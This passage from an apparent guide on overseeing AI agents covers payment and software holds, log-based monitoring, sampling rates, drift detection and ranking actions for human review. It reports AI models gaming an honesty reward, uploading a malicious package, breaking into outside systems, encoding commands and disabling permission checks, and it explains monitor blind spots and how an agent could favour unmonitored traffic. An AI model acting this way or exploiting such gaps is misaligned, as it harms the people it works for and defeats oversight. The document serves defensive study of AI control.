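Suppose payments have p = 0.001 and U = €4,000, and each hour of delay costs €0.50 per payment. A one-hour hold that catches 80% of the harmful payments saves 0.001 × 0.8 × €4,000 = €3.20 per payment and costs €0.50. A 24-hour hold that catches 90% saves €3.60 and costs €12, so the extra 23 hours save €0.40 and cost €11.50. Even a perfect reviewer could save no more than €4 per payment, so any hold longer than eight hours costs more than it saves.

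On the same figures, counting the hold time only during working hours can cost more than it saves. A payment requested at 02:00 would wait eight hours, which would cost €4 and save €3.20. The plan makes sense if delays cost less at night, as they probably do when the supplier is asleep.

In practice, q(d) tends to rise in jumps because it depends on when people look. If the manager checks the queue at noon and at 17:00, a two-hour hold on a payment requested at 14:00 catches nothing, while a hold until 17:30 may catch nearly everything she can recognise.

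Long holds become worthwhile if the company applies them only to suspicious payments. If one in 20 of those is fraudulent, the 24-hour hold saves €180 on average and still costs €12. This comparison leaves out two other costs, the reviewer's pay and any legitimate payments she cancels by mistake.

The company will have to guess some of these numbers, and p and U probably need the most care. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value affected the decision much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

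### Holds on emails, deletions and blockchain changes

Holds already in use last from a few seconds to a month.

| What the system holds | For how long | What happens if nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| An email in Gmail | 5 to 30 seconds | Gmail sends it |
| The deletion of an encryption key at Amazon Web Services | 7 to 30 days | Amazon destroys the key, and nobody can read the data it protects |
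| A payment that a UK bank suspects of being fraudulent | Up to 72 hours beyond the usual limit | The bank has to decide whether to pay or refuse |
| A rule change in Compound, a lending service that runs on a blockchain | Two days after the vote | Anyone can put the change into effect within 14 days, after which it expires |
| A software update from Dependabot, GitHub's updating tool | Three days after its release | Dependabot proposes the update |

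Gmail's hold gives senders time to notice a missing attachment just after they click Send, but it is too short for anyone else to review the message. The desktop version of Microsoft Outlook can hold outgoing mail for up to two hours, which would be more than enough time for the reviewer who needed six minutes to find the customer spreadsheet attached to the price list. There is little public evidence on how many mistakes such settings prevent.

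Soft deletion gives anyone who misses a record time to complain before the software erases it for good. Similarly, Amazon disables a key as soon as someone schedules its deletion, and customers can set an alarm that goes off if a program tries to use the key during the wait. A failed attempt to read the data shows that somebody still depends on the key. Reviewers learn much less from a hold that delays every effect until the end.

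Blockchain projects call their holds timelocks. Compound's users vote on changes to the programs that manage their deposits, and an approved change is public for two days before it takes effect. Depositors who dislike it can withdraw their money during that time, so the hold can protect people who have no power to cancel the change.

### Payment holds in Britain

In authorised push payment fraud, criminals trick people into sending them money. Victims in Britain lost £459.7 million this way in 2023, and 98% of the fraud went through a system that transfers money almost instantly, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). Banks previously had to complete or refuse most payments by the end of the next business day, but since October 2024 they have been able to take up to 72 hours longer.

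A bank can use the extra time only if it has found reasonable grounds for suspicion by the end of that next business day and needs longer to contact the customer or someone else. The FCA's *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024), a consultation by Britain's financial conduct regulator, gives an unusually large payment to someone the customer has never paid before as one example of such grounds. By the same deadline, the bank must tell the customer about the hold, the reason for it and what information would help, unless telling them would be unlawful. The bank also pays any interest and charges the delay causes, even if the payment turns out to be fraudulent. It does not have to compensate a customer who misses a profitable investment.

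In the calculation above, requiring evidence raises p for the payments that banks hold, so a wait of several days can be worthwhile. Making banks pay for some of the harm from delay discourages them from holding payments carelessly. The rules cover only sterling payments within the UK, so they would not help the kitchen company with its euro invoices.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports that, in cases that qualified for reimbursement, firms that had sent money to fraudsters recovered only 16% of it. Stopping such a payment therefore saves, on average, about 84p in the pound compared with trying to recover it afterwards.

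It is much harder to say how much fraud the holds have prevented. Before the change, the Treasury forecast a net benefit to businesses of £115.5 million over ten years, with a range of £38.5 million to £231 million. Frontier Economics found that the value of these scams was about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023. But Britain also began requiring banks to reimburse most victims that month, and Frontier attributes the fall at least partly to that requirement. One firm that introduced holds for higher-risk payments reported losses about 50% below its forecast, but it had also added new detection models and customer warnings.

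The FCA planned to collect figures that would allow a rough estimate of q(d), including how many delayed payments firms later completed, how many they identified as fraudulent during the extra time, and how long the delays lasted. In *Payments* (Blake, 2026), a Treasury minister's answer to a parliamentary question, the department said it did not collect data on the subject.

### Waiting periods for new software packages

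Programmers build most software from packages that other people publish and update. If an attacker takes over a publisher's account and releases a malicious version, automatic tools may install it within minutes. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* describes an attack on the Nx package in August 2025. The malicious versions appeared at 22:32 UTC. The package registry, npm, received a report about them at 02:44 the next day and removed them within an hour. By then, the attackers had stolen passwords and keys from thousands of developers. Anyone whose tools waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided the attack.

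GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains why Dependabot has waited three days by default since July 2026. GitHub reviewed 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026 and concluded that a wait could have kept out most of the short-lived malicious releases. In an earlier review by William Woodruff, described in Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026), eight of ten attacks had a window of less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have stopped most of them. Of these examples, this comes closest to a measured q(d).

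The true figure is probably lower, because both reviews looked only at discovered attacks and so missed any backdoor that nobody has found yet. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a package's own maintainers, or compromised build systems.

The benefit also depends on someone else examining new releases during the wait. Researchers and automatic scanners can do this without using a package in a real product, but some warnings may come from people who installed it immediately. Willison (2026) lists seven package tools that added or extended waiting periods between September 2025 and February 2026. As more people wait, fewer will be exposed to each attack, but there may be fewer early victims to report it. Losing those reports will matter little if scanners find most attacks.

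### Continuing other work during a hold

A hold disrupts an agent's work less if the agent has something else to do. Nannini and colleagues warn that if oversight creates a bottleneck, companies will be tempted to cut back on it. They propose software that traces which of an agent's planned actions depend on one another. It suspends only the actions that need the held action's output and lets the rest continue. Once someone has decided on the held action, the software checks the suspended ones against current conditions before running them.

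Suppose the agent is closing the month's accounts when the software holds the €4,000 payment. The agent can still chase customers who owe money and draft the sales report. It cannot yet mark the invoice as paid or email the supplier to confirm the transfer. If the manager cancels the payment, the agent does neither.

Tracing outputs alone would miss some dependencies. A second payment uses no information from the first, but if the account contains only €5,000, the company may not be able to make both. The software should therefore also track money, stock and any other limited resource that two actions might both use.

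Some systems hold an action until a particular event occurs. In *MemTX* (2026), which manages the shared memory of AI agents, a refund stays blocked until the agent has settled whether the customer is eligible, while tools with reversible effects keep working. *CoAgent* (2026) describes software for several agents working on the same systems. The software refuses external emails and payments until every agent earlier in the order has committed its work, then notifies the waiting agent. Holding an action this way suits cases where the company knows exactly which event it is waiting for, but the hold still needs a time limit in case the event never happens.

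If carrying on with other work reduces the cost of delay from €0.50 to €0.10 an hour, the 24-hour payment hold costs €2.40 and saves €3.60. It is now better than no hold, although the one-hour hold still saves more overall.

### Urgent repairs

In an emergency, a hold can cost more than it saves. Suppose the shop is offline and losing €600 of orders an hour, and the agent proposes a repair with a 1% chance of causing €10,000 of damage. If the manager would catch half of the bad repairs within ten minutes, a ten-minute hold saves €50 on average but costs €100 in lost orders. The OECD describes a similar conflict in climate policy, where postponing action may bring better information but allows more warming in the meantime.

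Compound ran into this problem in 2021, when a faulty change passed through its public waiting period without anyone stopping it. The system began paying out far too many reward tokens, putting about $80 million worth at risk. Nobody could switch the payments off, and a correction had to go through the same seven-day process of review, voting and waiting as any other change. During that week, someone triggered a routine transfer that exposed additional tokens worth tens of millions of dollars to the fault.

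A company can avoid this by exempting urgent repairs. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) describes such an exemption for security updates, which Dependabot proposes immediately. The exemption should not depend on the actor's own claim that an action is urgent. Dependabot identifies security updates from published advisories, so an attacker cannot skip the wait just by describing a malicious release as urgent. Likewise, the kitchen company could list a few emergency repairs in advance, such as restarting a server, and let them run at once if a separate monitor confirms that the shop is down. For less predictable cases, it could follow Nannini and colleagues' advice that the documentation for high-risk agents cover the consequences of not performing an action, including how soon the action has to happen.

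### Queues nobody reads

If nobody reads the queue, q(d) is zero however long the hold lasts. In April 2022, an attacker submitted a malicious proposal to Beanstalk, a blockchain project that issued its own currency. Beanstalk's emergency procedure required a one-day wait before a two-thirds majority could put a proposal into effect. The proposal was public all day, but nobody stopped it. The attacker then borrowed enough money to control the vote and emptied the project's funds, costing Beanstalk about $182 million.

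People may also open a queue without understanding what is in it. A reviewer who reads "run script 14 on server B" is unlikely to notice that script 14 deletes customer records. The announcement should state what will change, who or what it will affect, and when the chance to cancel ends.

The company can measure what share of held actions someone opens before release. If the share is low, a longer hold will probably just add delay. The company would do better to block its most severe actions unless someone approves them, and to stop holding the minor ones.

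### Announcements with effects of their own

Announcing a held action can sometimes cause the damage the hold was supposed to prevent. If the kitchen company tells an employee that she will lose access to the customer database in an hour, she has an hour to copy it. The company should remove access immediately and hold only new grants, since it can easily restore access removed by mistake. If it announces on its website that mixers will be 30% cheaper from Friday, customers may stop buying them at full price, and cancelling the discount on Thursday will not bring back the lost sales. A public timelock has the same problem with security fixes, because an attacker can read the waiting fix, work out the fault and exploit it before the fix takes effect.

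Announcing a hold can also help, because the message itself may prevent the loss. British banks hope that contacting a customer about a held payment will "break the spell" of the fraudster.

The company can tell only its reviewers about the pending price cut. This avoids alerting customers, but it leaves fewer people who might notice that the discount should have been 3%.

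## Reviewing actions after they have run

Blocking review and delayed execution both make an agent wait, so a company can use them for only some actions. It usually reviews the other actions after they have taken effect, using records of what the agent did. At OpenAI and Anthropic, AI models read these records first, and people read the few sessions the models flag.

### From the log to the repair

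Suppose the kitchen company's agent spends Tuesday evening merging duplicate customer records, and at 19:20 it deletes 60 records that have no duplicates. Software logs the request, every tool call and result, and the model's reasoning if the company has access to it. When the session ends at 21:00, a monitoring model reads the whole transcript, flags the deletions as going beyond the request and scores their severity. Another program discards flags that match known false alarms and ranks the rest. At 09:00 on Wednesday, a clerk confirms the mistake and stops the agent's next job. The database administrator then restores the records, which the shop software had only marked as deleted.

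More than 13 hours passed before anyone acted, but the software keeps deleted records for 30 days, so the company loses little.

Reviewing actions after they have run requires a log. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes how an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of outdated instructions, the agent launched subagents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record that could confirm this.

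The log should keep transcripts as well as the monitor's verdicts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering from May 2025 to April 2026. As ai.rud.is explains, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic still had transcripts, so it could run a newer model over them. Apart from deliberate tests, the model flagged 62, and the company found no concerning misuse in them. If someone had been getting help with a weapon, though, Anthropic could have discovered it almost a year late.

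Triage can miss a case that the monitor has already flagged. In its April 2026 alignment risk update, Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of cluster jobs by accident. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the next stage did not pass them to researchers, probably because it focused on behaviour that could lead to a catastrophe. That focus may suit researchers looking for sabotage, but the kitchen company should score severity by the damage done, since deleting its customers' records by mistake does as much damage as deleting them on purpose.

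A company that finds a problem late can still repair it thoroughly if it has saved an earlier version. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a copy of the model saved before it had learned these habits.

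### What a later reviewer can see

A reviewer who checks an action after it has run can see what happened next. Before a deletion runs, the reviewer has to guess whether a record is a duplicate, but by the end of the session the transcript may include an error message or a complaint from a colleague. Because nobody is waiting for the verdict, the company can also use a slower, more capable model, or have several models read the same session.

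Some misconduct is visible only across sessions. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use a stolen account or access key against the customer who owned it, and caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time, since each request could look harmless by itself. A blocking reviewer could search the same history, but the agent would have to wait during the search.

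Investigators can also experiment on a finished transcript. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, its Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, a public library that Python programmers install software from. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic later re-ran the model from chosen points in the transcript with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case the model stopped. Partly because of these experiments, Anthropic now also attributes the incidents to misalignment, in the form of biased reasoning and recklessness.

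More context can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested its new offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning, on the three July incidents, they caught two but missed the PyPI upload. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated and the upload as harmless. With this risk in mind, Auto mode's engineers hid the agent's own prose from the classifier. After the fact, a company could run one monitor with the reasoning and one without, and have a person review sessions where they disagree.

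### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The main monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most powerful models. It read everything the agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought, and OpenAI sent the more severe cases to people. The monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local setups.

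The monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, which is quick for a short session. But if an agent does something harmful in the first hour of a ten-hour session, the alert may come nine and a half hours later. The kitchen company could shorten that delay by treating each hour of work as a separate session, although the monitor would then have less context for judging each hour.

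In five months, the system raised no alerts at the highest severity level and about 1,000 at moderate severity, or about seven a day, which is few enough for people to read properly. Agents disguised commands by encoding them, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI thought the agents were mostly too eager to finish their tasks, and had found no sabotage or scheming.

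The absence of top-level alerts is stronger evidence that no top-level actions occurred when the monitor's recall for those actions is higher. If recall is 90%, the monitor would miss two such actions only 1% of the time, so there were probably none, or at most one. If recall is 10%, there would be a 5% chance of no alert even with 28 such actions.

OpenAI had no real cases on which to measure that recall. The monitor did flag everything that employees had reported independently, but employees report only what they happen to notice, and a carefully hidden backdoor would probably escape both them and the monitor. A monitor might also overlook misconduct by another copy of the same model, so OpenAI runs several monitors on each session, including older models. Anthropic looked for such collusion in a few small tests and reports nothing concerning, though it says the scenarios were probably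 not very realistic.

The five months of monitoring are fairly good evidence that OpenAI's coding agents rarely or never committed flagrant sabotage while writing openly about it. They are much weaker evidence about agents that hide their intentions, and no evidence about agents outside the monitored traffic, such as those that broke into Hugging Face in July during an unmonitored evaluation.

### Anthropic's offline monitors

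Anthropic reviews its internal traffic with two kinds of monitor. One reads only what the model wrote, including its reasoning. The other also reads the prompt, which in a long session contains the earlier actions and their results. The second kind costs more to run because it reads more text, so Anthropic applies it to a sample of the traffic and to everything the first kind flags.

Anthropic published test results for both monitors in April. The monitor that reads only the model's writing caught 96% of one set of stealthy attacks and 72% of a set of artificial examples. It sometimes missed cases where the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. The monitor with the full prompt caught every transcript in one set of artificial examples of dangerous behaviour, but only five of seven real sessions that staff had flagged as reckless or a security risk.

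The second monitor missed more attacks in long transcripts. Its recall on 20 difficult test cases was 87%, but this fell to 63% when the researchers put 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of harmless material before the attack, and to 32% when they put the same amount after it as well. Anthropic notes that this last test is less like its real setup, in which the monitor runs many times during a long session and so gets several chances to see an attack soon after it happens. Still, a company that reads each long transcript only once, at the end, should expect to miss more attacks.

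A staff member of METR, the research group that later investigated the Hugging Face incident, spent three weeks trying to get attacks past the system. The monitor usually caught about three-quarters of the strategies but almost never caught the best one.

The first stage flagged about 1% of the traffic checked by the second monitor, and a later filter removes 95% of those flags. At those rates, a million exchanges would produce 10,000 flags, and 500 would remain after the filter. Another program summarises the remaining cases and picks out the most concerning, and researchers read around 50 sessions a week from both monitors. When Anthropic inserted five test attacks into a day's traffic, the later stages passed on four. Five attacks are too few for a precise estimate, but if the monitor catches 87% of attacks and the later stages pass on 80% of those, researchers would see only about 70%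 of attacks.

### What sampling misses

Let s be the share of actions that the company checks, and r the chance that a harmful action leads to a correct alert if the company checks it. A single harmful action then has a chance of s × r of being found. If the action happens n times, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − sr)ⁿ.

This table applies the formula to the sampling rates in the August report, as ai.rud.is summarises them. It assumes r = 90% throughout, a round number for illustration.

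| Anthropic's internal traffic | Share checked | Chance of finding one harmful action | Occurrences needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with reasoning, from common agent software | 100% | 90% | 2 |
| Impactful tool calls by common coding agents | 25% | 22.5% | 12 |
| Output with reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 4.5% | 66 |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 0.18% | 1,663 |
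| All other traffic | 0.02% | 0.018% | 16,642 |

The categories overlap, so some actions are more likely to be checked than any one row suggests. Checking impactful tool calls at 25% rather than 5% reduces the number of occurrences needed from 66 to 12. The higher rate is a sensible use of a limited budget because a tool call that changes something can do more damage than one that reads a file.

The company can also work out how much it will lose before the first alert. On average, a harmful action happens 1/(sr) times before a check finds it, which is about 22 times at 5% sampling and between four and five times at 25%. If the kitchen company's agent keeps refunding €20 too much, the average loss is about €440 at the lower rate and €90 at the higher one. Either loss may be less than the cost of reading every session. But if each occurrence leaks the customer database, the company cannot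 accept even two before a check finds the problem.

Early actions in a long session are more likely to be reviewed, because each sampled tool call comes with the transcript up to that point. If an agent makes 20 more calls after a harmful one, there is a 99.7% chance that the 25% sample will include at least one of those later calls. The last call in a session is reviewed only if it is sampled itself. An agent that makes a mistake and then finishes is therefore less likely to be found out than one that carries on, although the monitor may overlook an early mistake in a long transcript.

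The formula assumes that every occurrence has the same, independent chance of detection. A monitor with 90% recall might catch each harmful action nine times out of ten, or it might always catch nine kinds of harmful action and never catch a tenth. In the second case, repeating the tenth kind of action doesn't make detection more likely, even if the company checks everything. The best attack strategy in the METR exercise was close to this second case.

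An agent could also choose the traffic that gets the fewest checks. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps in its coverage, but thinks its models are unlikely to exploit them without being told about them. It therefore treats the gaps roughly as a fixed reduction in recall. This is reasonable for accidents, which happen regardless of where the gaps are, but it would make the estimate far too optimistic for a model that deliberately avoids monitoring.

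Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi summarises the argument about reversible threats as saying that, to succeed even once, a model would have to think about the harm so much that the company would catch it at least once. This resembles the formula with a large n. thezvi doubts the argument partly because the dangerous behaviour might look much like the minor misbehaviour that staff already see and tolerate. Regardless, the argument has much less force for an irreversible action, because a single success may be enough and catching the next attempt will not repair the damage.

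Sampling is better for estimating how common a behaviour is. For example, Anthropic reports that its newer model Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched subagents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A company can use such figures to decide whether to retrain the model to correct a behaviour, without finding every instance of it.

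### Adding up weak evidence of drift

Goal drift often leaves only weak evidence in any one session. Suppose the kitchen company's agent tidies customer records, and in 10% of ordinary sessions it deletes something it was not clearly asked to delete. If it has drifted towards deleting whatever looks untidy, it does so in 21% of sessions. An alarm after every such deletion would be false about once every ten ordinary sessions, and staff would soon ignore it.

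In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page published a test for factories that needed to notice when a machine had started to produce more faulty parts. The cumulative-sum test keeps a running total. Each new observation raises the total if it is more typical of the faulty state and lowers it if it is more typical of the normal one. The total never goes below zero, so a long run of good behaviour cannot build up credit that hides a later change. In symbols,

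Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[f₁(xₜ) / f₀(xₜ)]).

Here Sₜ is the total after session t, and xₜ is what the monitor observed in that session. f₀ gives the probability of that observation under ordinary behaviour, and f₁ gives it under drift.

For the kitchen company's agent, each session with an unrequested deletion adds about 0.74 to the running total, and each session without one subtracts about 0.13. The total tends to fall when the agent behaves normally, so it stays near zero. Once the agent has drifted, the total rises by about 0.05 per session on average. The company raises an alarm when the total reaches 9.2. If the agent suddenly started making unrequested deletions in every session, the alarm would come after 13 sessions.

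Gary Lorden worked out in 1971 how quickly any such test can respond. Let γ be the mean number of sessions between false alarms, and D the average amount of information in one session after the change, here 0.05. When γ is large, the shortest achievable average delay, in the worst case, is roughly

ln(γ) / D,

and Page's test comes close to it. With γ = 10,000 and D = 0.05, the delay is 9.21 / 0.05, or about 184 sessions.

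Whether an alarm after 184 sessions is soon enough depends on how often the agent works. At 50 sessions a day, the alarm comes in under four days, and the administrator can restore everything. At five sessions a day, it comes after about 37 days, a week after the shop software starts purging the first records the drifting agent deleted. The company could extend the purge period to 60 days, which might be cheaper than improving the monitor.

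In this formula, the delay depends on the logarithm of γ, so accepting ten times as many false alarms shortens it by only 46 sessions. A monitor that extracts twice as much information from each session halves the delay to 92 sessions. Sampling lengthens the delay because the test uses only the sessions that are scored. If the company scores a random quarter of sessions, the test still needs 184 scored sessions, so about 737 sessions pass before the alarm.

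These figures depend on several assumptions. The company has to know how often the warning sign appears in ordinary sessions and roughly how often it would appear after drift. The sessions have to be independent, but an agent that reads notes from its previous session may repeat the same mistake. The change also has to be sudden and lasting. If the agent drifts slowly, the early sessions provide less evidence and the alarm takes longer. A small enough drift may hardly register, because with these settings the total rises on average only if unrequested deletions appear in more than about 15% of sessions. An agent that settles at 14% could continue for a very long time before the alarm goes off.

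The test also fails if the agent's ordinary behaviour changes. Suppose the company installs a new model that removes empty draft records as it works. Nobody objects, but unrequested deletions now appear in 20% of sessions. The total climbs almost as fast as it would under real drift, and a false alarm comes after about 200 sessions rather than 10,000. If the new model is instead more careful and makes such deletions in only 5% of sessions, real drift could double that rate to 10% without raising the total on average, because the test's baseline is still 10%.

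Updating the baseline automatically from recent sessions would fix the false alarms, but gradual drift could then become part of the baseline. It is safer to recalculate the baseline only after a known change, such as a new model or a new kind of task, and to have a person check a sample of the sessions used. The company can also give the agent the same set of test tasks every week. If the agent's behaviour on those tasks changes, a change in customers' requests can't be the reason. The tests may miss drift that comes from the agent's accumulated notes unless the company includes those notes in the tests.

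### The incident that Anthropic's first audit missed

A better monitor or statistical test cannot find an incident in transcripts that nobody checks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how the company began reviewing its own evaluations after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents on July 30.

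The company had used AI agents to choose those transcripts quickly, and their search missed a set of evaluations that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. According to Anthropic, the missing set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

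For the missing transcripts, s was zero, so a reviewer with perfect recall could have read all 141,000 and still reported three incidents. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress said Anthropic had not fully answered questions including which period, models and types of evaluation the reviewed runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. A company that publishes an audit should state what the audit covered along with the results, because readers need that information to judge whether there were other incidents.

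Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and subagent logs. A program first selected the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

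Finding all four again is some evidence that the second search works. A search that caught only half of such incidents would have found all four about 6% of the time. But Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search, so they are an easier test than unknown incidents would be. The search also started from signs of internet access, so it was not designed to find damage an agent did offline.

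The delay of about seven months limited what anyone could do with the discovery. Anthropic notified the affected organisations, which could then look for stolen data or unauthorised accounts, but the warning would have been far more useful to them in January. Anthropic has also studied the fourth incident less closely than the others, partly because it found this one later and partly because it involves an early version of an older model, trained on a considerably different mix of tasks. By the time the alert came, it had therefore also lost much of its value for preventing the next incident.

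According to thezvi, the late discoveries also weaken Anthropic's confidence that it would notice serious misbehavior by its models, since the company found the first three incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

Outside reviewers face the same limit on coverage. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers could check the report's reasoning but could not look for incidents it had missed. For METR's separate investigation of the four incidents, Anthropic has agreed to provide transcripts from outside the periods when they occurred and to let employees share confidential information. METR can therefore look for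 other incidents in places where Anthropic did not.

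## Dividing scarce review among tiers of actions

AI models can review nearly everything an agent has done, but people have time to check only a few actions before they run. Suppose the kitchen company's agents take 9,170 actions on an ordinary day, and its staff can review 70 of them in advance. Because requests arrive throughout the day, the company has to decide beforehand which kinds of action will get those reviews.

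### The priority rule

After-the-fact review can still catch a harmful action in time to repair part of the harm, so blocking review is useful only for what it adds beyond that. The unrecoverable loss is the harm that nobody can repair by the time after-the-fact review catches the action.

As before, p is the chance that an action is harmful and r the reviewer's recall. Let U now be the unrecoverable loss and t the minutes that one review takes. A blocking review saves p × r × U on average, so each minute of the reviewer's time saves

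p × r × U / t.

The company should start with the class of action that scores highest and work down until the reviewer runs out of time.

Severity affects this score only through U. If a mistake would cost €20,000 but a backup can undo nearly all of it, catching it beforehand saves little more than catching it an hour later. A company that ranks actions by severity alone will therefore spend much of its reviewers' time on expensive but repairable mistakes.

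### One day with 70 reviews

The figures below are illustrative. Every review takes the same time, and the reviewer catches 90% of the harmful actions in each class.

| Class of action | Number a day | Chance of harm | Total loss | Unrecoverable loss | Average saving per blocking review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits | 9,000 | 0.001 | €100 | €1 | €0.0009 |
| Payments | 50 | 0.001 | €5,000 | €4,000 | €3.60 |
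| Deletions with a backup | 100 | 0.002 | €20,000 | €500 | €0.90 |
| Public code pushes | 20 | 0.002 | €20,000 | €18,000 | €32.40 |

The 20 pushes come first, and the 50 payments use up the remaining reviews. Together they save 20 × €32.40 + 50 × €3.60 = €828 a day on average. Reviewing all 9,170 actions would save €926, so these 70 reviews provide 89% of the possible savings.

If the company ranks by total loss instead, deletions and pushes tie at €20,000. Picking 70 of those 120 actions at random gives about 12 pushes and 58 deletions, and saves about €430. If the company picks from all 9,170 actions at random, about 69 of the 70 are file edits and it saves €7.

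A count of caught mistakes would hide most of this difference. Random picks catch a harmful action about once every 16 days, and the priority rule catches one about once every 12 days. But nearly all the harmful actions that random picks catch are spoiled files, each with an unrecoverable loss of €1.

If nobody repaired anything, the day's mistakes would cost €5,950 on average. Repairs after later review could still recover most of that, up to €4,921, including €3,900 from deletions. The blocking reviews address the remaining €1,029.

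Payments and public pushes make up 0.76% of these actions, close to the 0.8% of tool calls that looked irreversible in Anthropic's study of agent use. A company whose agents do similar work might therefore be able to review every irreversible action. However, Anthropic's total includes calls that only read data, so irreversible calls are probably a larger share of the calls that change something. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and Claude judged each one separately, so it could not see harm that several calls caused together.

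The study also suggests that people do not yet allocate their attention according to potential harm. It found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Complexity is not the same as severity, but a company would be unlikely to choose this pattern deliberately.

Ranking actions by reversibility alone is also a mistake, because it ignores how likely and how severe the harm is. *POLAR* tested a program that refuses a change unless the program can find a good enough way to undo it. Across six models and three kinds of customer-service task, average scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations. One of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks. The scores measure how well the agents finished their tasks, not how much harm the program prevented, but they suggest that a blanket refusal stops a lot of legitimate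 work.

### How far to trust the ranking

Suppose restoring a backup leaves €2,500 of losses instead of €500. Reviewing a deletion is then worth €4.50, more than the €3.60 for a payment, so the company should move 50 of its daily reviews from payments to deletions. If it does not notice the change, it loses only €45 a day, because each of those reviews would be worth just €0.90 more.

Larger errors in the estimates cost far more. If the backup does not work at all, the unrecoverable loss is the full €20,000, and reviewing a deletion is worth €36, more than reviewing a public push. Spending all 70 reviews on deletions would then save €2,520 a day, while the original plan would still save €828. Ranking by severity would save about €2,480, close to the maximum. Testing the backup for an afternoon is therefore probably worth more than refining the other estimates for a week.

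The ranking also depends on the rule's assumption that later review catches every mistake. If it catches only 90% of harmful deletions and the company bears the full loss from the rest, the average loss that blocking could prevent rises from €500 to €2,450 per harmful deletion. If later review catches the same share of harmful actions in every class, deletions rank above payments once that share falls below about 92%. Even without a monitor, the company would surely notice if every order vanished, but it might not notice 40 missing records.

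The chance of harm is hard to estimate because harmful actions are rare. At 20 pushes a day, a chance of 0.002 means one harmful push every 25 days on average. Seeing none in 500 pushes would be weak evidence of a lower rate, since that would happen 37% of the time at 0.002. Pushes would still take priority over payments for review unless the company had overestimated the value of reviewing pushes about ninefold.

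Review times can also change the order of review. If a push takes 20 minutes to review and a payment takes two, reviewing pushes saves €1.62 per minute and reviewing payments saves €1.80, so the payments should come first.

Within a class, some actions are much more likely to be harmful than others. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, describes STEPGATE, a program that estimates the chance of error for each step a small AI model proposes. It passes doubtful steps to a larger model and requires more confidence for steps that could do more damage. On 52 test tasks, the system carried out two wrong actions with consequences outside the agent's workspace, compared with eight when the small model worked alone. Passing on a slightly larger share of steps at random left about six such actions. These numbers are too small to measure the benefit precisely, but as in the 70-review example, choosing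 the right steps helped more than choosing more of them.

### Queues and slow verdicts

Sending more cases to human reviewers, as a company unsure of its ranking may want to do, lengthens the average wait for a verdict. In a simple queueing model, with cases that arrive at random and vary in length, the mean time from request to verdict is 1/(μ − λ) hours, where μ is the number of cases a reviewer can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive per hour. If a reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour, the mean time is 10 minutes when six arrive each hour and 60 minutes when 11 do. The review itself averages five minutes either way, and the rest is waiting.

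The company's 70 reviews, spread over eight hours, come to 8.75 an hour, which gives a mean turnaround of about 18 minutes. Suppose the reviewer also gets every alert from an AI monitor that checks file edits. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the rate Anthropic published for auto mode, 9,000 edits produce 36 false alarms a day. Cases then arrive at 13.25 an hour, faster than the reviewer can handle them, and the backlog grows by ten cases a day. The company would be delaying its checks on payments and public pushes to investigate edits with an unrecoverable loss of €1.

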